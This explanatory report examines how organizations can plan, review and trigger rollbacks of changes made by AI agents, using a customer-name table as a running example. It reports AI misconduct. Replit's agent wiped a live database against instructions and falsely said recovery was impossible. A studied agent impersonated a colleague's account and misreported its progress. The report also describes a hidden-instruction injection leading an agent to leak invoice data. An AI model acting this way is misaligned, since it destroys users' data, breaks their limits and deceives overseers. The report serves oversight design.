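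**No stake in approval** removes the incentive to overlook a fault, though it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Whoever runs the checker shouldn't lose a bonus or miss a deadline when it blocks a change, and the checker's training shouldn't reward it for letting changes through. The company will then have to accept more delays and set limits on false alarms.

An ordinary program can meet all four conditions. For the customer table, the database team could write the rehearsal's comparison program in advance and run it under an account the agent can't use. The program would still miss anything the team left out of the comparison, and it couldn't assess whether 2,000 customers should have received an email.

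## What does change management require of a rollback plan?

IT departments were separating these jobs long before AI agents. Change management is the process by which an organization decides which changes to its live systems may go ahead. In a company with a formal process, an engineer who wanted to split the name column would go through roughly these steps:

1. The engineer files a request that describes the change, the reason for it and how to back it out.
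2. A colleague assesses what it might break, such as an import program that relies on column order.
3. A manager or a committee, often called a change advisory board, approves the request or turns it down.
4. The engineer makes the change at an agreed time and follows the back-out plan if it fails.
5. Someone checks the result and closes the request.

*NIST 800-53 CM-3*, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, also includes unscheduled and unauthorized changes in the process. If an agent edits a table without being asked, the organization still has to account for the edit.

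Some changes skip one or more of the five steps. ITIL, a widely used guide to running IT services, lets organizations approve "standard" changes in advance if they are routine, low-risk and well understood. Emergency changes get a faster review. Since an agent may make hundreds of small changes a day, a company may want to approve them all in advance as one standard change, "updates to the customer table". But people understand a standard change well because they have made the same one many times, whereas an agent may write a new command each time it uses the same tool.

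### What the rules ask for

Four sets of rules show how much an organization must do about rollback. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalog of security controls for US federal agencies. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) binds banks, insurers and other financial firms. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard, while ITIL is only advice.

| | Who writes the rollback plan? | Who approves the change? | Must anyone test the rollback? |
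|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Not specified, and not every change needs a plan | A body that the organization chooses | No |
| European Commission regulation | Not specified, but the firm must assign responsibilities | People independent of those who request and make the change | Not explicitly |
| PCI DSS | Not specified | Authorized parties | Not explicitly |
| ITIL | Usually whoever proposes or builds the change | A person or group suited to the risk | Yes, as advice |

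None of them prevents an agent from writing the plan.

#### NIST

The control statement in CSF Tools' *CM-3* requires organizations to review each proposed change with explicit attention to its effects on security and privacy, but the control doesn't require a back-out plan. Open Security Architecture reproduces NIST's description of the analysis of those effects, which includes studying design documents and operating procedures and considering the effects on suppliers.

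The NIST control closest to rollback requires keeping earlier configurations, which include things like settings and software versions. myctrl.tools' *CM Configuration Management* lists it only for systems where a failure would have moderate or high impact. An agency could keep the old structure of the customer table, as this control requires, and still have no copy of the middle names.

Other NIST controls require organizations with moderate- and high-impact systems to test changes before finalizing them and to test backups at regular intervals. For high-impact systems, they must also try restoring from a sample of the backups. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE CM-4(2)*, the organization must verify after a change that the affected security and privacy controls still work. An agency could pass all these tests without testing the rollback for a particular change.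 In the customer example, the join is wrong even though the split runs without errors, the backups are readable and the access rules still work.

#### The EU regulation

Article 17 of the EU regulation applies to all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. It requires firms to identify fall-back procedures and who is responsible for them, including for "aborting changes or recovering from changes not successfully implemented".

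The article also requires firms to test changes in a controlled manner. It lists the fall-back procedure as a separate requirement and doesn't say that firms must test it, though a strict auditor might read the testing requirement as covering it. The parent law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires firms to test backups and restoration periodically, which leaves the same gap as NIST's controls.

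The phrase "not successfully implemented" fits a change that visibly fails. But the name split raises no error, so a firm might never start its fall-back procedure.

#### PCI DSS and ITIL

PCI DSS 3.2.1 explicitly required back-out procedures for changes. Version 4.0, published in 2022, requires procedures for handling failures and returning to a secure state, which is a different goal from restoration. A shop that took its damaged customer table offline would be in a secure state, but its customers' names would still be wrong. The tests required by the standard check whether the change harms security.

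The 2011 edition of ITIL's *Service Transition* advises against approving a change until someone has worked out what to do if it fails. It says people should establish that the remedy is viable, for example by testing it, and acknowledges that some changes cannot be reversed. Organizations can ignore this advice, and those that follow it still have to choose the test data.

### Privacy rules can spoil a rehearsal

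The EU regulation may make a good rehearsal harder. Article 16 allows test environments to store production data only in anonymized, pseudonymized or randomized form. Suppose a privacy tool replaces every customer's name with a random first and last name. The copy still has 100,000 rows, but none of them has a middle name, so a rehearsal on the whole table would miss the faulty join.

A better tool would replace "Ana María López" with a name that has the same number of words, such as "Eva Lucía Torres". But whoever sets up the tool has to know that the number of words matters, and the next fault may depend on accents, hyphens or length.

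The article also has an exception that avoids this problem by letting a firm use real data for a specific test and a limited time, if the relevant department approves and the firm reports this use to its risk managers. The extra paperwork seems worth it for a change that will destroy data.

### Two-phase deployment

Engineers can also reorganize a change to make it simple to roll back. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes how Amazon does this when updating software that runs on many servers.

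The most common obstacle Amazon found was a change in the format of data that programs store or send each other. For example, a new version of a program might compress its files before saving them. Once it has saved some, engineers can't go back to the old version, because that version can't read compressed files.

Amazon solves this by splitting the change in two. Suppose a service stores its data in the XML format and its engineers want to switch to JSON.

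1. In the Prepare phase, they install a version that can read both formats but still writes XML. If they need to go back, the old version can read everything, because no JSON exists yet.
2. In the Activate phase, they install a version that writes JSON. If they need to go back, they return to the version from the Prepare phase, which can read both.

Each phase can be reversed on its own, but the two can't be reversed together, because the original version can't read the JSON files written after activation. Amazon therefore waits between the phases, usually for a few days, until it is confident that it won't need the original version again.

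It also checks that every server has completed the Prepare phase. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, but any unprepared server will fail when it reads data in the new format. Knight Capital's losses began after an update missed one of its eight servers.

After activation, the service must still be able to read XML until a separate program has rewritten all the old files, a process engineers call backfilling.

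#### Testing the way back

The need for such care isn't always obvious from the code. In another example from AWS, two servers exchange a signal every five seconds to confirm that they are running. An engineer changes the interval to ten seconds by editing one number. During the update, servers with the old version close the connection when no signal arrives within five seconds.

Amazon therefore tests the rollback in a test environment with realistic traffic. Engineers install the new version on about half the servers, then on the rest, and then go back to the old version in the same stages. Each stage lasts long enough for every background job to run at least once.

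Two earlier test environments had missed errors that later appeared in production. Neither ever had the old and new versions running side by side, because one had a single server for each service and, in the other, engineers updated all the servers at once to save time. An update also has to reach programs that read a new format before programs that write it, and a rollback has to go in the opposite order.

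AWS assumes that both versions of the software work as intended and that only the move between them is risky. In the customer example, the new version itself is faulty. A two-phase change would keep the old names available for longer, but someone would still have to notice the fault.

### The customer table in stages

The company could divide its change like this:

| Stage | What happens | Rollback |
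|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The company adds two empty columns and updates every program to read either form of the name | Reinstall the old programs and drop the empty columns |
| Fill and compare | The agent fills the new columns, and a separate program joins each pair and compares it with the full name | Empty the new columns |
| Activate | Programs use the new columns and copy any name correction into the old one | Switch the programs back to the full name |
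| Retire | Programs stop using the old column, but it stays in the table | Copy recent corrections into the old column, then switch back |
| Delete | A scheduled job drops the old column | Restore it from a backup |

The comparison in the second stage would find all 3,000 damaged names. As long as the old column exists, a rollback doesn't have to reconstruct any middle names.

The comparison shows only that no words are missing. If the agent corrects its split by putting everything except the last word in the first-name column, "Ana Ruiz Soto" becomes "Ana Ruiz" and "Soto". Joining them gives the right full name, but her surname may be "Ruiz Soto". The old column never recorded where the surname began, so the company may have to ask her.

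Keeping both forms up to date goes beyond Amazon's example, where activated servers write only the new format. It lets the company undo activation without losing the 150 corrections, but damaged names could overwrite the old ones. Suppose the company activates the change without fixing the damaged names, and Ana then changes her phone number. A program that saves her whole record might join "Ana" and "López" and write the result over her old full name. To prevent this, programs should update the old column only when a customer edits a name, and the company should resolve every mismatch before activation.

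#### Gradual release

The company can also activate the change for a few customers first. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes this for machine-learning models. The system sends a small share of requests, called a canary, to machines running the new version and monitors them for a set period. It moves the remaining requests only if the canary succeeds. It can also move them in several equal steps.

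This works only if the alarms can detect the errors the change causes. If the company tried the new columns on 1,000 customers, or 1% of the total, about 30 of them would see a shortened name, but no page would crash or load slowly. The stopping rule would have to include a signal such as names that don't match the old column or an unusual number of name corrections.

Like a rehearsal on a small sample, a small release can miss rare cases. It limits how many people a mistake affects, but it doesn't replace the full comparison.

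#### Delayed deletion

Only the last stage destroys information, so the company should delay it until a mistake has had time to show up. Railway's 48-hour delay gives a customer time to notice that a whole database is missing, but a missing middle name might go unnoticed for months if the company prints full names only on its quarterly contracts. A sensible minimum would be to wait until every background job has run at least once, which is Amazon's rule for tests.

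Storage is hardly an obstacle, since 100,000 names take up about two megabytes. Privacy is a bigger problem, because if a customer asks the company to erase their data, it must also erase the name from the old column.

The agent shouldn't be able to shorten the delay. If someone later asks an agent to tidy the table, it might mistake the unused column for clutter and drop it. The company can prevent this by letting only a scheduled job drop the column. The job would run under another account and repeat the comparison first. For backups, an optional NIST control requires two authorized people to take part in any deletion.

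### Can a second copy of the model approve the change?

The EU regulation requires firms to keep the function that approves changes independent of the functions that request and implement them. It doesn't mention AI agents, so if one agent splits the names and a second instance of the same model approves the change under a separate account, whether the firm complies depends on how one reads "function".

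According to the regulation's introduction, the separation is meant to ensure objective evaluation and avoid conflicts of interest. A firm could argue that the two instances perform different functions, especially if different departments configure them. But although the second instance has no bonus at stake, it is likely to share the first's assumption that names have two words. When the rule applied only to people, a separate approver was automatically a different mind, so the regulation didn't need to require one. The second instance may meet the conditions for independence on credentials and incentives, but not the one on a different model.

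The NIST control on deleting backups leaves less room for argument, because NIST explains it as requiring two qualified individuals. Two agents wouldn't qualify.

A human approver may not satisfy the EU rule either. ServiceNow's agent asks a user to approve each draft, including the back-out plan. If that user also requested the change, the firm still needs someone else to approve it.

Account names can also hide a lack of independence. An acting agent might start a reviewing agent, give it instructions and receive its approval. A gate that only checks for two different accounts would accept that approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* notes that existing authorization systems typically record only the most recent caller. It proposes recording the whole chain of delegation, in which each agent has less authority than whoever appointed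 it. A gate could then detect that the acting agent had appointed its own reviewer. The design's tests covered the core program that makes these decisions, not a full system with live agents.

### Official guidance on agents

Cyber security agencies from five countries jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Under the heading of resilience, the guidance recommends that organizations keep earlier versions of a system, so that they can return it to "known-good agent behaviours" if it starts to act unpredictably.

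The phrase "agent behaviours" suggests going back to an earlier version of the agent, which wouldn't repair the customer table. Elsewhere the guidance tells operators to decide when to "roll back autonomy and access in response to failures", which means taking permissions away from the agent. It comes closer to addressing how to undo an agent's work when it lists "auditing and reversibility following task execution" among the points where people should have control. Its conclusion advises "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

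The guidance recommends testing the procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, but it doesn't call for a rollback plan for each action or for testing such a plan.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "multi agent approval for moderate stakes actions". For high-stakes actions, they also want a person to approve. They don't require the approving agents to use different models, so three copies of one model could approve the faulty split. Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must be involved, and they should classify actions partly by reversibility. An agent therefore can't skip review just because it believes its join will restore every name.

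The guidance also recommends human approval before an agent deletes critical records, which would cover the full-name column. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. Read strictly, that advice might rule out letting an agent change the live customer table at all.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* to the Australian government's technical standard for AI also recommends "kill switches, rollback, and secure decommissioning" to stop an agent, contain the harm and "restore the last known safe state". Restoring that state goes beyond reverting the agent's behavior, but the addendum mentions it under decommissioning, as part of shutting a system down. The "last known safe state" also depends on what someone has checked. If nobody had compared the names, the company might count the damaged table as safe.

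Singapore's government revised its framework for AI agents on May 20, 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version includes case studies of how organizations deal with problems such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. An approver may be especially prone to this bias when the same agent has written the change, the risk analysis and a tidy back-out plan.

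## How much do human reviewers catch?

A person can read an agent's plan before the change starts, approve or refuse each command while it runs, or judge the result afterwards. Automation bias can weaken review at any of these points, but even a suspicious reviewer may miss a bad rollback plan. In the customer example, the plan is to join the two names again and drop the new columns, which sounds like the obvious way to undo a split. Suppose the approval page also shows five random customers, each with their original name and the name the rollback would restore. All five pairs will match 86% of the time, because only 3% of customers have names of three words or more.

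### Approval boards

A 2021 review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined change advisory boards as part of how financial firms manage technology changes. It analyzed over one million changes from 2019, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary, *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected none.

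The law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* that the FCA suggested boards may work more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. Most firms told the FCA that they were confident in their ability to assess risks. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, thinks they were probably overconfident, because the FCA's other findings don't support their view.

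Engineers who expect hard questions may fix a weak plan before they submit it, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that boards miss faults. A better measure would be the share of faulty plans that a board stops, but measuring it requires someone to find the faulty plans independently. Some bad changes did get past the firms' checks. Changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents and 24% of the high-severity ones.

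The other main evidence comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA, unrelated to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which shares the acronym), a Google research program that surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by a board or senior manager outside the team slows delivery. The researchers found no evidence that more formal external review is associated with fewer failed changes. Their book *Accelerate* (2018), quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, had already reported that external approval had "no correlation with change fail rate". DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger, riskier batches, and that people far from a change may not understand its implications.

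Both sets of findings are correlational. A bank with fragile old systems may have a strict board because its changes often fail. If the board prevents some of those failures, the bank could end up with the same failure rate as a company with more reliable systems and no board. The data would then show no correlation even though the board helped. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the FCA found that firms with longer-standing governance arrangements had more successful changes, but those firms may also have had better engineers.

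Failure rates also reveal little about back-out plans, because a change that succeeds never puts its plan to the test.

### Reading plans and code

In an experiment reported in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Users who took part in planning and execution could repair imperfect plans, but in some tasks their involvement made the plan worse. People also trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans seemed plausible. The agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to spot.

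A good explanation can also influence reviewers. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 111 students and 14 professionals chose between two AI-written fixes for each of four real security flaws. Both fixes passed the relevant tests. Apart from correctness, participants favored fixes that clearly explained how they removed the flaw, preserved what the program already did and looked easy to install. When the researchers falsely told them that a human had written one of the two fixes, some participants switched to that one. These preferences don't reliably indicate whether a rollback works, since a model can explain the faulty join as clearly as a correct one.

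Reviewers who spend longer on AI-written work don't necessarily read it more thoroughly. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labeled some parts as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at complex code when it had the label, but their eyes jumped just as far between stops, which suggests that they skimmed just as much. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't measure how many the participants found.

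*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they read a list of an agent's steps. A new display organized around the task's requirements made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. One possible reason is that it put conspicuous green check marks beside requirements, including some it had wrongly confirmed. A green "rollback tested" mark might have the same effect if the test covered only easy cases, such as names like "John Smith".

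Many changes by agents get no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined code changes that agents submitted to popular software projects. For 84% of these changes, the project's records showed either no review or reviews only by other agents. Some maintainers may have read the changes without commenting.

### Approving commands one at a time

Claude Code used to ask for permission before most actions by default. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them.

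Anthropic paid for a study with 1,053 professional testers to see how many dangerous commands people catch. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Security researchers call this loss of attention "approval fatigue."

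Anthropic's automatic check, a model that evaluates each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so blocking every command that either the testers or the model rejected would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the permission requests with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than a bad rollback plan that looks sensible.

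Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users may reject a plan because they want something different, but the gap suggests that people think harder about one plan than about each of a hundred commands. A company might therefore get a better review by presenting the action and its rollback together than by asking about each undo step.

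Requests that show only a command also make it hard to judge what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the request gave too little information, for example by asking to run a script without showing what the script would do. Some reports had both problems.

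Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents weren't more careful either, as 70% of them often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest.

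In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to databases and production settings without much scrutiny. The survey can't show whether reading diffs caused this, since more careful developers may also be more likely to read them.

Some users replace approval with monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Monitoring can work well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is less useful when the agent drops a database column, which can take less than a second.

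#### Does a reversibility gate ask less often?

Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that could reduce approval fatigue by asking only about actions that are hard to undo, but it would not have reduced the number of requests. Across 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a rule that asks before every write. Both would have made the same number of requests in 1,196 of the runs.

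The gate lets an action through if the earlier state can be restored exactly, but these runs evidently contained few such actions. Waghmare and Sufi also simulated saving a private copy of a file before an agent added to it. This made some actions restorable but removed only one request. A company that also saved copies of its database tables might avoid more requests. Asking only about the most severe actions would have reduced the number of requests to 1,087, but that rule caught the fewest attacks.

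### Judging the result afterwards

Patil and colleagues designed GoEx so that people review an action after it runs, because they thought results were easier to judge than code. This may be true because, according to Krentsel and colleagues, people can often judge a particular behavior more easily than they can state the general rule. For example, Ana María López would notice at once that "Ana López" was incomplete, even if nobody at the company had written a rule about middle names.

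But an employee who looked at the damaged table would see a column of ordinary names. Review after the action is easier only when the fault is visible in the result, like overlapping text on a web page. To find the fault in this table, the employee would need to compare the new names with a saved copy of the old ones.

The fault may also take time to appear. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that feedback on an agent's action can come late, after other changes have built on the mistake. In the customer example, 150 people had corrected their names by the time anyone at the company noticed the problem.

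A later review also can't help with actions that can't be undone. For these, Patil and colleagues propose limiting the possible damage in advance, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which actions can be left to a later review.

Preventing a bad action may also be more reliable than expecting users to correct it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of oversight method had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

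### What to show the reviewer

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the display matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

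The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the display showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
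| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display included a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the events behind it. The information came from a record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. Stating it didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two displays. Reviewers may also do worse in real use, where far fewer than half of requests are harmful.

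More information also takes longer to read. A reviewer would need more than 17 hours to review the 1,904 requests from Waghmare and Sufi's gate at 33 seconds each, and less than nine hours at 16 seconds each.

For the customer table, a useful approval page would show:

- what the user asked for, in the user's own words
- the exact action and undo steps, and the table they would change
- the result of a rehearsal on the full table, such as "97,000 names restored, 3,000 changed"
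- some of the changed names, such as "Ana María López" becoming "Ana López"
- what has no saved copy and what no rollback can undo, including the 2,000 emails

A reviewer who can see the changed names no longer has to think of middle names. But this works only because a program has already compared every row. If the agent wrote the result, it might report that all 100,000 names would be restored, and the page would make the faulty plan more convincing. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias they want to prevent. They didn't test whether reviewers would notice such a summary.

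The page should also let the reviewer do more than approve or refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users specify whether they are denying one action or ruling out a whole approach. If the reviewer refuses only the command that drops the full-name column, the agent may look for another way to remove it. An instruction never to delete the column without a complete copy also rules out other ways of doing so.

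### Which questions need a person?

The best argument for human review is that people know things that aren't in any log. A clerk may remember that Ana asked on the phone for her middle name to appear on her contract. The legal department may need every customer's full name even though no program uses it. Krentsel and colleagues argue that some of what people want from software is unstated, and that only people with the right authority can decide what is acceptable.

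People can also answer for their decisions. If the company accepts damaged names, a manager can explain the choice to customers or a regulator and face the consequences. But a manager can hardly take responsibility for a loss that the approval page didn't show. People also don't have to check every step to keep their authority, and Krentsel and colleagues suggest that they delegate routine decisions within set limits.

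Anthropic tested an early version of its automatic check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The user could have said immediately whether they had agreed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

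There is also evidence that people and models catch different faults in code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on past code changes with known bugs. The best one missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had found before accepting the change (it caught 79.6%). It also caught 64.2% of the known bugs that the reviewers had missed and people had found only afterwards. Human review did much better here than in Anthropic's study, perhaps because a developer reading code pays closer attention than a tester clicking through requests.

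A company could divide the questions about its customer table like this:

| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Does every restored name match the original? | A program, which can compare 100,000 rows |
| Has anyone edited a name since the agent did? | A program, if the database records edits |
| Does the saved copy exist, and can the company restore it? | A program, by restoring it to a test table |
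| Did the user agree to delete the old column? | The user |
| Is any remaining loss acceptable? | A person responsible for the customer records |
| Who has already seen or used the wrong names? | A program for emails and database access, and staff for phone calls and printed contracts |
| What should the company tell the 2,000 customers? | A person |

DORA recommends a similar division for ordinary software changes. Colleagues and automated tests check the details, while the board coordinates teams and advises on business trade-offs, such as whether an earlier release is worth the risk.

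But if programs handle all the routine cases, people may lose the practice they need for the difficult ones. Krentsel and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the agent's recommendation, perhaps starting with a counterexample. The company could show its reviewer "Ana María López" and ask what the table should contain after a rollback before showing the agent's plan.

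## Who decides to roll back, and who confirms that it worked?

Even a carefully reviewed and approved rollback plan does nothing until someone decides to use it. In the Replit incident of July 2025, a false report from the agent nearly prevented that decision.

### Replit

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. The sequence of events below comes from his posts, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), and from SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

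1. Lemkin told the agent to make no more changes without permission.
2. Some database queries came back empty. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies.
3. The agent admitted the deletion, but reported that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of the data.
4. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

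Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on July 20 that the deletion should never have been possible and that the company had backups. He explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson says the agent "hallucinated" that it couldn't restore the data. Yet The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit documentation that already stated, correctly, that a rollback also reverted database changes.

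Replit then made the agent search the documentation so that it would give users more accurate information. Replit also gave each app separate development and live databases. Its *Production databases* page confirms that changes made during development no longer directly modify live data.

The separation also changed what a rollback does. SaaStr's app had kept development and live data in one database, so rolling back the app could bring back the live records. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, rolling back to a checkpoint now never changes the live database, which the user has to restore separately. An agent that had learned from the 2025 incident that rollbacks recover live data would now make the opposite mistake, telling its user that a rollback will restore the data when it won't.

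Replit's pages differ even on how a rollback treats the development database. *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, an older page, describes a rollback that leaves this database alone unless the user selects an extra option, while the newer page describes one that includes it automatically. Users should therefore check any claim that recovery is possible or impossible against the current system.

### Who notices that something is wrong?

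A measured threshold, a person or the acting agent can trigger a rollback, and each tends to miss different problems.

| Trigger | What it catches well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | Damage that quickly changes a number, such as the error rate | Damage that nobody measures |
| Person | Results that look wrong to someone who knows the data | Damage that happens at night or stays out of sight |
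| Acting agent | Failed commands and results that contradict its expectations | Mistakes that fit what it already believes |

STRATUS's severity rule and an alarm during a gradual release both use a threshold. For the customer table, the company could set an alarm on the number of customers who correct their names each day. If that number is normally five and rises to 50 the day after the change, an alarm set at 20 would go off that day.

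An alarm shows that something is wrong, but not which change caused it. Knight Capital's staff, for example, made matters worse by removing code that worked. The safest automatic response is often to stop further changes and call someone. An automatic rollback makes sense when the cause is clear, the system still has the old state, and nobody has changed anything since.

The acting agent is poor at deciding by itself when to roll back. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

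Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It had no reason to request a rollback because, as far as it could tell, nothing had gone wrong.

Noticing a problem late can be as bad as not noticing it. Replit keeps seven days of continuous history for the live database by default, though some plans allow 28 days, and users can choose six hours or turn the history off. If a customer reported a missing middle name on the tenth day, the default history would no longer contain the name.

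### An agent that can only ask

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (September 2026) describes a design in which the acting agent can request a rollback but can't restore anything itself or choose how far back to go. Its rollback tool accepts only a reason. The request goes to a reviewer, which is another language model call. If the reviewer agrees, a separate step looks for the latest checkpoint that avoids the problem, to keep as much good work as possible.

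This separation prevents the agent from throwing away an hour of work over a moment's doubt, or from picking a convenient checkpoint that wipes out too much or leaves the original mistake in place. The system also refuses a rollback request if the agent has done nothing since the last one, so the agent can't get stuck in a cycle of empty rollbacks.

An agent that sees no problem won't ask, so the system also schedules reviews. After each one, the reviewer gives the work an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps before the next review:

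L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

With the default limits of four and eight steps, an urgency of 1 leads to another review after four steps, and an urgency of 0.5 after six. Either interval could be too late for the customer table. If each of the agent's four actions took one step, it could send the emails before the first scheduled review.

The reviewer might not object anyway. It looks for signs such as repeated actions and actions without effect, and the name split shows neither. It also uses the same model as the acting agent, so it may share the agent's assumptions. The researchers used the same model so that a stronger reviewer couldn't explain their results.

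They compared several triggers on simulated science tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3:

| What could start a review | Tasks completed | Rollbacks per task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only | 73.4% | 0.86 |
| A fixed schedule only | 74.5% | 0.51 |
| The agent and a fixed schedule | 69.0% | 1.17 |
| The agent and an adjustable schedule | 76.8% | 0.92 |

Adding a second trigger helped only with the adjustable schedule. With the fixed schedule, the system rolled back most often and completed the fewest tasks. The differences are small, and chance may explain some of them. Nobody else was working in these simulated worlds, so a needless rollback only wasted time.

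### Does permission to act include permission to undo?

Once someone has decided to roll back, the undo steps still need permission to run. Designers disagree about where that permission should come from.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* treats the decision to roll back as part of the original permission. If a policy allows an action while some condition holds, it also allows the compensating action if the condition later fails. Actions that nobody can compensate for need explicit permission in advance.

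Agent libOS takes the opposite view. It can't yet compensate for effects on outside services, but Zhang specifies that any future compensation would count as a new operation that needs its own authority, audit record, and check on where information goes.

#### An urgent failure

Suppose an agent changes a setting on a shop's website at 3 a.m., and half the orders start to fail. The system has a copy of the old setting and can restore it at once if permission for the change includes permission to undo it. If a person has to approve the undo and takes 40 minutes to respond, the shop keeps losing orders in the meantime.

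Separate permission doesn't have to be slow, though. In Agent libOS, a permission can cover one resource, expire at a set time and work only once, and a fixed policy can replace human approval. So the company could issue two permissions together, one to change the setting and one to restore its saved value once within 24 hours.

#### A compensation that moves money

Suppose an agent charges 400 customers $50 each for a renewal and then concludes that the charges were a mistake. The compensation is a $20,000 refund. Under the five-plane rule, the agent's permission to collect money would also let it pay money out.

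The agent may be wrong about the mistake. Some customers may also have already received a refund from the company's staff or their own bank. If the agent refunds them again, the company has to undo the second refund by asking for the money back.

With a separate permission for refunds, the company can allow only one refund per charge, to the original card and up to the original amount. It can also require a person's approval once the total passes $1,000. Waiting a few hours for approval does little harm when the charge was $50, but a mistaken charge of $5,000 might leave a customer unable to pay rent. The company should agree beforehand on a faster procedure for such cases.

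Expiry dates cause trouble for the implied permission too. In the five-plane architecture, every permission expires, so a company would have to decide whether Monday's permission to make a change still covers undoing it on Thursday. Letting the permission lapse may block a rollback that the company needs, while extending it lets the agent keep some of its power for as long as anyone might want to undo the change.

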